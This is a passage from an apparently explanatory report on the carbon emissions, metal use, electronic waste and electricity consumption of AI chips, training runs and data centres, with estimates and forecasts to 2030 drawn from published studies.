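In the last case, cleaner factories would cut emissions more than a further gain in operations per joule. If half of manufacturing emissions come from electricity, as TSMC's reports suggest, then supplying the factories with 90% clean power would cut manufacturing emissions by 47%. Factories are further from running on clean power than data centres are, because most of them are in Asia, where Google's figures show a much lower share of clean power.

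Manufacturing's share of a chip's lifetime emissions also depends on how hard the chip works. Lees-Perasso and colleagues compared two A100s in France, where most electricity is nuclear. Manufacturing causes about 10% of lifetime emissions for a card that trains models non-stop at 400 watts, and 25% for one that serves users at an average of 125 watts. On the American grid, the share for the card serving users would be only 6%. These percentages include the card and its own electricity, but not the server or the cooling.

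### How soon a new chip repays its emissions

Companies often replace working hardware with more efficient models. Morand, Ligozat and Névéol (2024), in *How Green Can AI Be?*, warn that this can shift the burden from electricity to manufacturing. Whether the exchange reduces emissions depends mostly on the grid:

months to repay = emissions from making the new chip ÷ (electricity saved per month × carbon intensity)

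Google's figures allow a comparison between the emissions from making a TPU v6e and the electricity it saves by replacing older v5e chips. In Google's data centres, a v6e performs about 250 × 10¹⁸ operations a month. It uses 0.86 kWh per 10¹⁸ operations, including cooling, while the v5e uses 2.16. One v6e does the work of four to five v5e chips and saves about 330 kWh a month. Making and delivering it, with its share of a new host server, causes 583 kg of emissions. This figure excludes construction of the building, which already exists.

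Verheyden and Eeckhout, in *Characterizing the Intergenerational Carbon Footprint of AI Infrastructure*, list carbon intensities of 384 grams per kWh for the United States, 555 for China and 29 for Norway. On the American grid, the v6e saves about 126 kg a month and repays its emissions in less than five months. In Norway it saves less than 10 kg a month and needs five years. The same calculation for a TPU v5p that replaces v4 chips gives much longer times:

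| Replacement | Electricity saved per month | China | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e by v6e | 330 kWh | 3 months | 5 months | 5 years |
| TPU v4 by v5p | 74 kWh | 22 months | 31 months | 34 years |

The v5p uses only 15% less electricity per operation than the v4, and making one and its share of the server causes 884 kg of emissions.

Even the first row may be too favourable to replacement. The v6e used 60% less electricity per operation across Google's data centres, but only 36% and 26% less on two training jobs that Google ran on both generations. With those smaller savings, a v6e running in the United States would take 10 or 14 months to offset the emissions from making it, and one in Norway would take 11 years or more.

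Few chips last that long. Schneider and colleagues assume six years of use. Falk and colleagues assume three, partly because the GPUs in one large supercomputer lasted about that long. People in the industry told the French researchers that chips last two to four years. Replacing a working chip early will therefore usually increase emissions on a grid as clean as Norway's, but it reduces them on an average American or Chinese grid if the efficiency gain is large.

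For a company that needs more capacity anyway, the newer chip is the better choice for limiting emissions on any grid. Either chip has to be manufactured, and the newer one causes lower emissions per operation from both manufacturing and electricity use.

The repayment calculation assumes the owner retires the old chips and doesn't increase the computing workload. Verheyden and Eeckhout point out that companies often keep older generations running alongside new ones. They modelled a company that adds each new TPU generation without retiring the last, with each generation doing the same amount of work. Its monthly emissions rose 1.44-fold from the v4i to the v6e, even though the newer chip emits about a third as much per operation. When they assumed the work grew as fast as the computing used to train leading models, emissions rose 359-fold. The 359-fold figure is far too high for the whole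 industry, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the supply of chips.

### Metals and electronic waste

Life cycle assessments express metal depletion in kilograms of antimony-equivalent, which weights the amount of each metal by how scarce it is compared with antimony. Making an A100 uses about 0.006 kg of antimony-equivalent. The heat sink, which is 98% copper, accounts for 80% of this, and the circuit board, with its gold contacts, for 14%. The processor and memory, which cause most of the carbon emissions, contribute little to metal depletion.

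Electricity also accounts for a much smaller share of metal depletion than of carbon emissions. For the A100s that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 in Iowa, Falk and colleagues attribute 97% of the carbon emissions to electricity but 71% of the metal depletion to manufacturing. Copper mining and processing release toxic substances, and the copper heat sink causes 91% of the cancer-related toxicity from making the card.

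Morand and colleagues found that metal depletion per card stayed roughly flat from 2013 to 2024, but this follows from their method. Their formula for metals has the same three parts as the one for carbon, and the constant part, which they took from the A100, makes up more than 99% of the result for every card. Real cards vary more than this; the ADEME study gives 0.0025 kg for Nvidia's small L4 and 0.0061 kg for the A100.

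Newer chips may well need more metal, since they give off more heat. Nvidia's eight-GPU board weighs 24 kg with H100s and 32 kg with B200s. The B200 board is also 2.3 times as fast on 16-bit numbers, so it weighs about 40% less per unit of computing. Morand and colleagues estimate total metal depletion at 18.7 tonnes of antimony-equivalent for the cards sold in the year to September 2024.

Including their share of the boards, those cards weigh about 9,000 tonnes. If they last three years, owners will discard them in 2026 and 2027. The servers around them are much heavier. Peng Wang and colleagues estimated in *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that generative AI could produce 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste in total between 2020 and 2030. The range is wide because the total depends on how fast AI use grows. Even the upper figure is small next to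 the 62 million tonnes of electronic waste the world produced in 2022 alone, according to the United Nations.

Using a chip for four years instead of three cuts the carbon emissions and metal use from its manufacture, per hour of use, by a quarter. But constant heavy use heats chips and wears them out sooner, and a company with a limited power supply has a strong reason to replace them with more efficient ones before they fail.

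Schneider and colleagues estimate that recycling the metals could offset at most 4% of embodied emissions. The harm from disposal is much less certain, because the databases used for these assessments cover only legal waste treatment, not illegal dumping.

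## Energy used to train individual models

Training a model has a start and an end, so outsiders can estimate the energy used from the number of chips, their power draw and how long they ran. The energy used by the largest training runs has roughly tripled each year since 2020, even though chips have steadily become more efficient. In 2022, researchers at Google predicted that emissions from training would soon stop growing.

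### A forecast of falling emissions

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) forecast that total emissions from training would level off and then fall before 2030 if the whole field adopted four practices.

Some estimates of the emissions from machine learning have been far too high. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that one automated search for a better language model design had emitted 284 tonnes. Google, which had run the search, later calculated 3.2 tonnes. Strubell's team had assumed older chips in an average data centre, which made the estimate 5 times too high. They had also assumed that the search tested full-sized models, when it tested small ones, which added a factor of about 19. Other researchers then mistook the emissions of the search, which happens once, for those of training the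 resulting model, which were under 2.4 kg.

The table lists the four practices and the gains Patterson's team expected from them. The last column applies the practices to the Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models are based. It compares training the original Transformer on a graphics chip in an average data centre with training Primer, an equally good design from 2021, on Google's TPUs.

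| Practice | Typical gain | Gain for the Transformer, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient model designs | 5–10× | 4.2× |
| Chips designed for machine learning | 2–5× | 13.7× |
| Cloud data centres with less overhead | 1.4–2× | 1.4× |
| Locations with cleaner electricity | 5–10× | 9× |

The first three practices together cut energy use 83-fold. With cleaner electricity as well, emissions fell 747-fold. In a second comparison, of much larger models, OpenAI's GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh) to train in 2020 and caused 552 tonnes of emissions. A year later, Google trained GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model that scored higher than GPT-3, using 456 MWh and causing 40 tonnes of emissions.

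These gains are for models of similar quality, but developers mostly use better methods to build better models. Two of the practices also yield little further gain once a company has adopted them. Between 2019 and 2021, reducing data centre overhead added nothing more to the Transformer's gains, and moving to cleaner locations added only a factor of 1.5. Better designs and chips still cut the energy needed for the same quality 7.7-fold in those two years, or 2.8-fold a year. Total training energy would fall only if developers scaled up training more slowly than that.

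Patterson and colleagues also measured Google's company-wide energy use for one week each April from 2019 to 2021. Machine learning consistently used 10–15% of the energy while performing 70–80% of the computing operations. They took this steady share as a sign that efficiency was keeping up with demand. But Google's total energy use was rising, so a constant share still meant more energy for machine learning every year. The share could also have grown substantially within that range, since a rise from 10% to 15% is a 50% increase.

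An early independent check partly supported the forecast. *Counting Carbon* (2023) examined 95 models from a nine-year period and found no consistent rise in training emissions within each task. Emissions from machine translation models had peaked in 2019. This fits the view that efficiency gains can offset growing demand for computation when the task stays the same, but by then language models had begun to take on many tasks at once.

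### Estimates for 234 models

Clément Morand, Aurélie Névéol and Anne-Laure Ligozat tested the forecast on a larger sample in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, which they published in 2025 and revised in 2026. They started from 897 models in Epoch AI's database of notable models, which are those that advanced the state of the art or had a large influence. Only 234 came with enough information for an estimate. The researchers calculated the chip-hours for each model in one of two ways:

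chip-hours = training time × number of chips (131 models)

chip-hours = operations performed ÷ (peak speed per chip × 27%) (103 models)

The first method is more reliable because it uses what developers published about the run. The second needs a correction because chips rarely work at their peak speed. To estimate this correction, the researchers compared both methods on 100 models, after removing 19 with implausible results. Training had taken about 3.7 times as many chip-hours as the peak speed implied, so the chips had averaged about 27% of their peak. That is lower than the 38–43% for Llama 3.1, but plausible for a sample that includes many teams with less experience. Assuming 20% or 35% instead changed the average estimate by only 10–17%, partly because most of the models did not need the correction.

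Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 57 million chip-hours on A100s. At 400 watts each, the chips alone would use 22.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Processors and memory in the servers bring this to 27.4 GWh, and cooling and other overhead bring it to 32.8 GWh. With average American electricity, this would cause about 12 kilotonnes of emissions, and including a share of the emissions from manufacturing the hardware brings the total to about 15 kilotonnes. Manufacturing makes up a fifth of that total, far more than in Falk and colleagues' estimate for the same chips, largely because this estimate includes the host servers and assumes they stand idle half the time.

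The method assumes that chips always draw their full rated power. In their earlier study, Morand and colleagues judged that this at most doubles the estimate. Even half of 32.8 GWh would be 13 times what GPT-3 used. The emissions estimates are less certain than the energy estimates, because the researchers assign each model the average carbon intensity of electricity in its developer's country. They estimated emissions of 220 tonnes for the language model BLOOM, while published figures are 50–80 tonnes.

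Energy use and emissions in the sample both grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025, even though the chips' computing per watt also grew exponentially. Developers used more chips per model, and the runs on the most efficient chips tended to use the most energy. Release date explains only about a third of the variation in energy use, and developers still release small models that need little energy.

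The researchers also simulated electricity whose carbon intensity fell by 25% a year from 2019, to 18% of its original value by 2025. Emissions per model still rose, because each year's cut can offset only a 33% increase in energy use and doesn't reduce emissions from manufacturing. Such cuts can't continue for long, because even the cleanest national grids emit 15–20 grams per kilowatt-hour.

### What explains the increase?

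Morand, Névéol and Ligozat conclude that developers have used efficiency gains to build larger models and that these gains have not reduced the burden. They consider this consistent with a rebound effect. The evidence for rising energy use is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

A database of notable models, meaning those that advanced the state of the art, will contain many of the largest training runs but miss the small models that thousands of companies and universities train without anyone recording them. The researchers could use only about a quarter of the notable models, and those from secretive developers are less likely to be included. For 30 of the 234 models used, the estimates cover only the later adjustment of an existing model, not its original training. The study is good evidence that prominent models take more energy to train than they used to, but it can't be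 used to estimate the energy of all training.

Its measure of software efficiency is weaker. The researchers divided the number of training operations by the model's number of parameters. The result stayed level or rose, which they took to mean that growing demand had outweighed improvements in software. But training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so the measure mainly reflects how much text the developer used. A small model trained on ten times as much text scores ten times worse, even if it ends up as capable as a much larger model and cheaper to run.

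Mixture-of-experts models distort such ratios in the other direction, because they have many parameters but use few of them at a time. GLaM was 19 times as efficient as GPT-3 in energy per parameter, which the researchers also calculated for their sample. But training GPT-3 took only 2.8 times as much energy as training GLaM. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GLaM only to match GPT-3's quality would have halved its energy use, which makes the gain at equal quality about 5.6-fold.

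Chip efficiency and the energy used to train individual models both increased over time, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The correlation doesn't prove a rebound effect. Companies might have trained larger models anyway, because investors gave them more money and larger models performed better. Proving a rebound effect requires an estimate of how much training companies would have done if chips had not become more efficient.

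### How efficiency and power add up

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* studies the machines that companies use for training. It compiles data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and calculates trends from the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started running.

| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed (16-bit) | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
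| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× |

The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so they contributed equally to the roughly 2.5-fold annual growth in total speed. Dividing 2.5 by the 1.34-fold annual gain in speed per watt gives power growth of 1.87-fold a year, well within the interval for the measured trend. Power per chip grew about 1.2-fold a year (1.6 ÷ 1.34). Measured in doublings, about a third of the growth in speed came from better efficiency and two-thirds from using more power.

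The 2.5-fold growth happens to match that of global chip sales, but it applies to the largest machines, not the whole industry. The dataset covers only 10–20% of global capacity. Its power figures are peak requirements, not the electricity the machines actually used, and where owners had not published them, the researchers estimated them from the type and number of chips.

Summit, a record-holding supercomputer owned by the American government, needed 13 megawatts in 2019. Colossus, a later record holder built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025. Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit but needed 23 times the power, so speed per watt had risen only about 2.5-fold. The general trend over six years would have given a larger gain. The difference is probably because Summit was exceptionally large for its time and was designed for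 science.

### Energy per training run

The energy used by a training run depends on its length as well as the machine's power, and runs have become longer. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. This figure counts the operations developers performed, so it already includes any savings from better software. Only better hardware can reduce the energy needed for those operations. If computing per watt improves by 34–40% a year, energy per run grows 3.6- to 3.7-fold a year.

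Multiplying power by training time gives a slightly lower rate of about 3.1-fold a year. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, found in 2025 that the power needed for the largest runs had grown 2.2-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year. The difference between the two results is small compared with the uncertainty in the growth of compute, which has an interval of 4- to 6-fold.

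Estimates for individual models suggest a similar rate:

| Model | Year | Training energy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1.3 GWh |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 33 GWh |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | roughly 300–400 GWh |

xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run. Ostrovsky compares its energy to what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That comparison must include fuel for cars, heating and industry, since the town's homes would use less than 20 GWh of electricity. Americans use about 80 MWh of energy per person for all purposes, which makes the total roughly 300 GWh. A calculation from the operations gives about 400 GWh, if the H100s reached half their rated efficiency and the rest of the data centre used as much power as the chips. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, energy therefore rose 230- to 310-fold in about five years, or roughly threefold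 a year.

Longer runs explain a large part of this increase. Training GPT-3 took 405 chip-years, or about 15 days on 10,000 chips, at an average of 3.6 megawatts. Many recent runs have lasted more than 100 days. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a chart based on Epoch AI's database, puts the largest run at just over 100 megawatts, about 20 times GPT-3's power. Over five years, that would be 1.8-fold growth a year, less than Epoch AI's 2.2-fold. Growth since GPT-3 looks slower because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. The chart also omits recent models whose developers have not published enough for an estimate.

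Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and leading models will reach this limit around 2027. Developers could then accept slower growth in compute or use more chips at once. If compute kept growing 5-fold a year with no increase in training time, power would have to grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold. The energy per run would be the same in both cases, since it depends on the number of operations and not on how quickly the chips perform them. Epoch AI and EPRI expect training time to keep growing slowly and forecast that the largest runs will draw 4–16 gigawatts in 2030.

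Companies are building data centres that could support much larger runs. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold a year), while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold a year). These rates imply that computing capacity per unit of power has grown by about 43% a year. That is slightly faster than the long-term trend, but power capacity at the largest sites is still more than doubling every year.

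### A scenario with 359 times the emissions

The 359-fold rise in monthly emissions that Verheyden and Eeckhout calculated combines two trends. From the TPU v4i of 2020 to the v6e of 2024, lifetime emissions per operation fell 2.93-fold, while the compute used to train a leading model grew 677-fold, from 4 × 10²² to 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The result is a scenario based on several assumptions, not an estimate of what Google or the industry emitted.

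The model assumes that the company never retires hardware, so TPU v5e chips are still running when the v6e arrives and cause about a third of the final emissions. It also spreads each chip's manufacturing emissions over only the months since the chip entered service. Because the comparison takes place six months after each launch, the newest chips are assigned very high manufacturing emissions. If the company instead retired its old chips and the model spread manufacturing emissions over six years, emissions would rise 231-fold (677 ÷ 2.93).

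The scenario also requires each new model to finish training as quickly as the last. Real training runs became about four times as long over this period, so developers needed only about a quarter as many chips at once as the scenario implies.

The scenario's most important assumption is that all of the company's computing grows as fast as the largest training run. The total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grew more slowly, by about 2.3-fold a year, or 37-fold over the same four years and four months. If the company's computing had grown at that rate, and its emissions per operation had improved as much as the TPUs' did, its emissions would have risen to about 13 times their starting level. Efficiency gains would still have fallen far behind demand, but by much less than in the scenario.

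Verheyden and Eeckhout consider their choice conservative, because the number of tokens Google processed for users rose 50-fold in one year. However, tokens are a poor measure of energy, since the energy used for a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold over the same year.

### The rest of model development

The final training run uses a small part of the energy needed to develop a model. Companies also run experiments, train smaller versions and abandon models that disappoint them. Ostrovsky reports that final runs made up less than 25% of the research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. For a model like Grok 4, a share of 25% would mean that development used well over 1,000 GWh in total.

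Epoch AI and EPRI estimated in 2025 that AI's power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and use by customers. Newer figures suggest that final training runs take a smaller share, at least at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), research and development used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If final runs were still under a quarter of research and development compute, they used less than an eighth of the company's total.

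Patterson and colleagues' forecast covered the total footprint of training, not just the largest run. OpenAI's capacity was 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. If power was divided the same way as compute, research and development had about 0.95 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It can't have had more than OpenAI's entire 0.6 gigawatts a year earlier, so its power would have grown at least 1.6-fold.

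The forecast runs to 2030 and depends on the whole field adopting the four practices, so it could still come true. But the leading companies already use specialised chips, efficient data centres and mixture-of-experts models, and their training energy keeps growing. Cleaner electricity is the practice with the most room for improvement, but if energy per run triples every year, carbon intensity has to fall by two-thirds every year just to keep the emissions from powering the largest run constant. Three such cuts would take the American average from 384 grams per kilowatt-hour to about 14, which is lower than the cleanest national grids today.

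## Total power and electricity used by AI hardware

Nobody meters the total electricity used by AI hardware, so researchers estimate it by counting chips, counting the factory capacity that produces them, or modelling data centres. Once corrected for differences in what they measure, the estimates for 2025 range from about 50 to 155 TWh, or 0.2–0.5% of the world's electricity. The total is growing by at least half each year, and perhaps doubling. Training Grok 4 used only about 0.2% of the electricity that the world's AI-focused data centres consumed in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

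### The combined growth rate

The total computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the energy efficiency of leading chips grows about 1.4-fold a year. The total rated power of each year's new chips therefore grows about 1.8-fold a year. To keep that power flat, efficiency would also have to grow 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months instead of every two years.

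The 1.8-fold growth rate is based on the efficiency gains of leading chips. Using the slower gains of the average Nvidia chip (23% a year) would raise it to 2.0-fold. The rate also describes rated power instead of actual use. This greatly affects the size of the total but has little effect on its growth, because a constant ratio of actual to rated power cancels out when growth is calculated.

The ratio may fall slowly. Smith and colleagues expect training's share of the power used by AI servers to drop from about 35% in 2024 to 20% in 2030. Servers that wait for users' requests draw less power on average than servers that train models, but under Smith and colleagues' assumptions, the shift lowers the average draw by only about a tenth over those six years.

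Other evidence supports growth of about twofold a year. The IEA uses satellites to track "AI factories", large data centres built for AI. Their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, or grew at least 2.1-fold a year. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimates that the electricity used by servers designed for AI rose 84% in 2025. The IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres is lower, at 50%.

| What is growing | Growth per year |
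|---|---|
| Rated power of new chips, using the efficiency of leading chips | 1.8× |
| Rated power of new chips, using the efficiency of the average Nvidia chip | 2.0× |
| Capacity of AI factories (IEA) | at least 2.1× |
| Electricity used by AI servers, 2025 (Gartner) | 1.8× |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres, 2025 (IEA) | 1.5× |
| Electricity used by all data centres, 2025 (IEA) | 1.17× |

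The IEA's growth rate is probably lower because of a difference in definition. Gartner's figures imply that AI servers used 52 TWh in 2024 and 95 TWh in 2025, which is an increase of 50 TWh after adding about 15% for cooling and power losses. The IEA's figures imply a similar increase of 52 TWh, but from a higher starting level (103 to 155 TWh), presumably because AI-focused data centres also contain other equipment whose electricity use grows slowly. Delays between the sale and installation of chips can't explain the lower rate, because a constant delay leaves the growth rate unchanged.

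### Counting chips

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW of power, including their servers and cooling. The chips themselves account for 12 GW, which Epoch AI multiplies by 2.5 to include everything else. The total is close to the peak demand of New York State (31 GW) and well above that of the Netherlands (19 GW).

Epoch AI's sales database earlier put the figure at just over 10 GW for the chips and more than 20 GW in total. The newer estimate is higher for two reasons. It fills in missing sales for the last quarter of 2025 by extending the sales growth of Nvidia, Google and AMD since early 2024, and it multiplies chip power by 2.5 instead of about 2 to get total power. It leaves out chips sold before 2022, but these are too few to change the total much.

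If all this hardware ran at full power for a year, it would use 263 TWh. That is an upper limit for the chips counted, since it assumes that every chip is installed and never idle.

### Counting packaging capacity

*Artificial intelligence*, a 2025 commentary by Alex de Vries-Gao in *Joule*, starts from the factories that make AI chips instead of the customers who buy them. Nearly all advanced AI chips made in 2023 and 2024 went through TSMC's advanced packaging, which mounts each chip's parts on a piece of a silicon wafer. The number of wafers therefore limits the number of chips.

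Analysts estimate that this process had capacity for about 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. Nvidia used 44% of that capacity in 2023 and 48% in 2024. One wafer is enough for 29 Hopper-generation chips, so the 115,059 wafers that de Vries-Gao assigned to Hopper in 2024 could yield 3.3 million chips. Adding 800,000 from 2023 gives a total of 4.1 million. The estimate is plausible because Nvidia reported 4 million by late 2025, a count that includes later sales but excludes China.

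De Vries-Gao then converted chips into electricity:

| Chips made in 2023 and 2024 | Nvidia and AMD | All makers |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the chips | 3.8 GW | 6.7 GW |
| With the rest of the server (79% more) | 6.8 GW | 12.0 GW |
| At 65% of rated power, with a PUE of 1.2 | 5.3 GW | 9.4 GW |
| Electricity over a full year | 46 TWh | 82 TWh |

The second column is much less certain. Nvidia and AMD used 57% of the packaging capacity over the two years. Other companies, such as Google's partner Broadcom, used the rest for custom chips with unpublished specifications. De Vries-Gao assumed these chips need as much power per wafer as Nvidia's and AMD's.

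TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity again in 2025. If the power of new chips also doubled, AI hardware would draw 23 GW by the end of that year, nearly half the average power used by all data centres in 2024. According to VU Amsterdam, where de Vries-Gao is a doctoral researcher, his later study of AI's carbon and water footprints used the same figure.

The 23 GW estimate implies more hardware than Epoch AI's 30 GW because it is for actual power draw, while Epoch AI's figure is a maximum. Without the adjustments for load and overhead, the chips in de Vries-Gao's estimate have a combined rating of about 16 GW, over a third more than the 12 GW in Epoch AI's count. Some of the difference may come from his method, which counts what a factory could produce rather than what customers bought. He warned that low yields in a newer version of the packaging process could slow production in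 2025.

### Modelling data centres

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Our World in Data gives the agency's split as 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres and 330 TWh for the others. If electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50%, it accounted for about three-quarters of the total increase, and use at the others grew by 6%.

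Gartner's total for 2025 is 447 TWh, while the Energy Institute's, based on data from S&P Global, is 788 TWh. The IEA's total of 485 TWh leaves out electricity for mining cryptocurrency, which probably accounts for half to two-thirds of the gap between it and the Energy Institute's. The rest may come from differences in method. Our World in Data explains that S&P Global starts from the capacity of data centres and has to assume how much of it they use, while the IEA tries to estimate the equipment's consumption more directly. Neither organisation publishes its full method.

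Data centres' power capacity is a poor guide to how much electricity they use. Gartner puts their power demand at 104 GW in 2025. Drawing that much power all year would use 911 TWh, about twice Gartner's estimate of what they used. Smith and colleagues cite a similar figure for the United States, where data centres use about half the grid capacity they have reserved. Operators keep spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance, and new buildings fill up gradually.

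### Why the totals differ

Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW is equivalent to 263 TWh a year at full power, while the IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres is 155 TWh. Comparing the two requires several corrections, which together more than account for the difference.

The first adjustment is for timing. The 30 GW figure is for the end of 2025, but the IEA's figure covers the whole year. If capacity doubled steadily over the year, the average was about 22 GW. Installation also takes time, and a three-month delay would lower the average to about 18 GW. The average overhead factor of 2.0 also suits a full-year estimate better than the peak factor of 2.5.

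The largest correction is for load. De Vries-Gao assumed that AI servers draw 65% of their rated power on average, but the assumptions of Smith and colleagues give a little over 40% for the 2024 mix of training and answering users. They assume that a server draws 75% of its rated power when active and 20% when idle. If training servers are active 80% of the time and servers answering users 20%, they average 64% and 31% of rated power, respectively.

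| Correction to Epoch AI's 30 GW | Electricity in 2025 |
|---|---|
| None: all chips at full power all year | 263 TWh |
| Average capacity during 2025 | 190 TWh |
| Three months between sale and first use | 159 TWh |
| Average overhead instead of peak overhead | 128 TWh |
| Servers draw 65% of rated power | 83 TWh |
| Servers draw 40% of rated power (instead of 65%) | 51 TWh |

The corrected estimate from chip counts is therefore well below the IEA's 155 TWh. The IEA counts whole buildings, which may also contain storage, ordinary servers and older chips. If that is the main reason for the gap, the IEA's figure is too high for AI chips and their servers. But the chip-based estimate could be too low. Three months is only a guess, and nobody outside the companies has good data on how busy inference servers are. Idle servers may draw more than the 20% assumed here, which would raise the lowest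 result considerably.

The other methods give estimates in between. Gartner's 95 TWh for AI servers rises to about 109 TWh with cooling and power losses. The hardware in de Vries-Gao's estimate comes to about 142 TWh, counting a full year of electricity use for chips from 2023 and 2024 and half a year for those from 2025. All of these estimates are consistent with a total of roughly 100 TWh, give or take 50%, for accelerators and the servers around them.

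### The United States

The most detailed public model covers only the United States, which has bought about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022. Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab count the servers shipped each year, remove those past their assumed lifetime, and multiply the rest by an average power draw and by PUE. They estimate that all American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, which was 4.7% of the country's electricity and 14% more than in 2023. They project growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, to about 302 TWh.

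Other figures for the United States differ widely. Canary Media cites nearly 313 TWh for 2025, a third more than the 234 TWh that Smith and colleagues' growth rate implies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026) reports that a Harvard-led study found 82 TWh, or 1.8% of national consumption, for 403 hyperscale sites over 12 months from May 2024. The study left out the many smaller data centres.

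Smith and colleagues could not fully verify their inputs either. Their shipment data assign all of the world's custom AI chips to the United States, which makes the American total somewhat too high. Google, for example, also runs TPUs in the Netherlands and Taiwan.

### AI's share of the world's electricity

The world generated about 31,800 TWh of electricity in 2025. Our World in Data calculated from the IEA's figures that all data centres used 1.5% of it and AI-focused ones 0.5%. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy the world uses, so AI's share of all energy was between 0.1% and 0.2%.

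Data centres account for a larger share of growth in electricity demand than of total demand. Global electricity demand rose 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. That is around 900 TWh, of which data centres added 70 TWh, or nearly 8%. Factories, electric vehicles and air conditioning still contribute far more to rising demand than AI does.

Data centres' share of electricity use can be much higher locally because companies build them close together. Data centres use more than 20% of the electricity in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. In Oregon their share rose from about 3% to 23% in a decade, and they account for 96% of the growth in the state's electricity sales since 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). These figures include all data centres, whether or not they run AI.

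### Forecasts for 2030

The main forecasts from 2026 all have data centres' electricity use or capacity at least nearly doubling in five years.

| Forecast | 2025 | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April: all data centres, world | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | 14% |
| IEA, April: AI-focused data centres, world | 155 TWh | 465 TWh | 25% |
| Gartner, June: all data centres, world | 447 TWh | over 1,200 TWh | at least 22% |
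| Smith and colleagues, June: all data centres, United States | 234 TWh | 649 TWh | 23% |
| BloombergNEF, July: capacity, United States | 47 GW | 118 GW | 20% |

The IEA's forecast is the most cautious. The agency expects shortages of memory chips, grid connections and equipment such as gas turbines to slow construction in the next few years, and thinks faster growth is more likely after 2030. It also expects growth to depend on investor sentiment. Gartner expects a later and milder slowdown. It forecasts that AI servers will use 84% more electricity in 2026 and 48% more in 2027, when they will use more than conventional servers.

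Smith and colleagues give a range of 521 to 843 TWh for the United States in 2030, with a central forecast of 649 TWh. Shipping 15% fewer AI chips than expected would lower the central forecast to 578 TWh, while their case with busier inference servers results in 782 TWh. The ends of the range combine all the low or all the high assumptions, so neither is likely.

The forecast for 2030 hardly depends on how efficient future chips will be. The research firm that supplied the shipment data counts every future high-end GPU as an Nvidia B300, because the supply of silicon limits production and a chip's power rises with the area of its silicon. The model adds up the electricity this silicon will draw, however many operations it performs. This amounts to assuming that companies will use any gain in operations per joule to do more computing.

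The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of its April 2025 report, projects that faster progress in hardware, software and buildings would lower data centres' electricity use in 2035 by more than 15%, to about 970 TWh. Use levels off only in the "Headwinds" case, at around 700 TWh, because companies adopt AI more slowly and build less. Growth is then low enough for efficiency to offset most of what remains.

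*Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, forecasts 118 GW of American data centre capacity in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. BloombergNEF compared its construction forecast with a forecast of chip sales, which would require 42 GW more capacity in 2030, according to Utility Dive, and 63 GW more by 2033. Either the chips go elsewhere, customers buy fewer of them, developers build faster than ever, or companies retire old chips early to make room for new ones. With early retirement, efficiency gains do hold down electricity use, since the owner gets more computing from the same power.

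### What a tripling would mean for compute

The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use in five years, which is growth of about 25% a year. At that rate, if computing per watt keeps improving by 40% a year, their total computing can grow by 1.25 × 1.4, or about 1.7-fold a year. That is slower than the current growth in annual sales of compute, which is 2.5-fold a year.

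Over five years, growth of 1.7-fold a year multiplies computing by about 16, while growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies it by almost 100. Sales growth would have to slow even more than growth in the installed stock, because the 2025 stock was small compared with that year's sales. For the stock to be 16 times larger in 2030, sales would need to grow only about 1.6-fold a year. With efficiency gains of 23% instead of 40%, even less computing would be possible.

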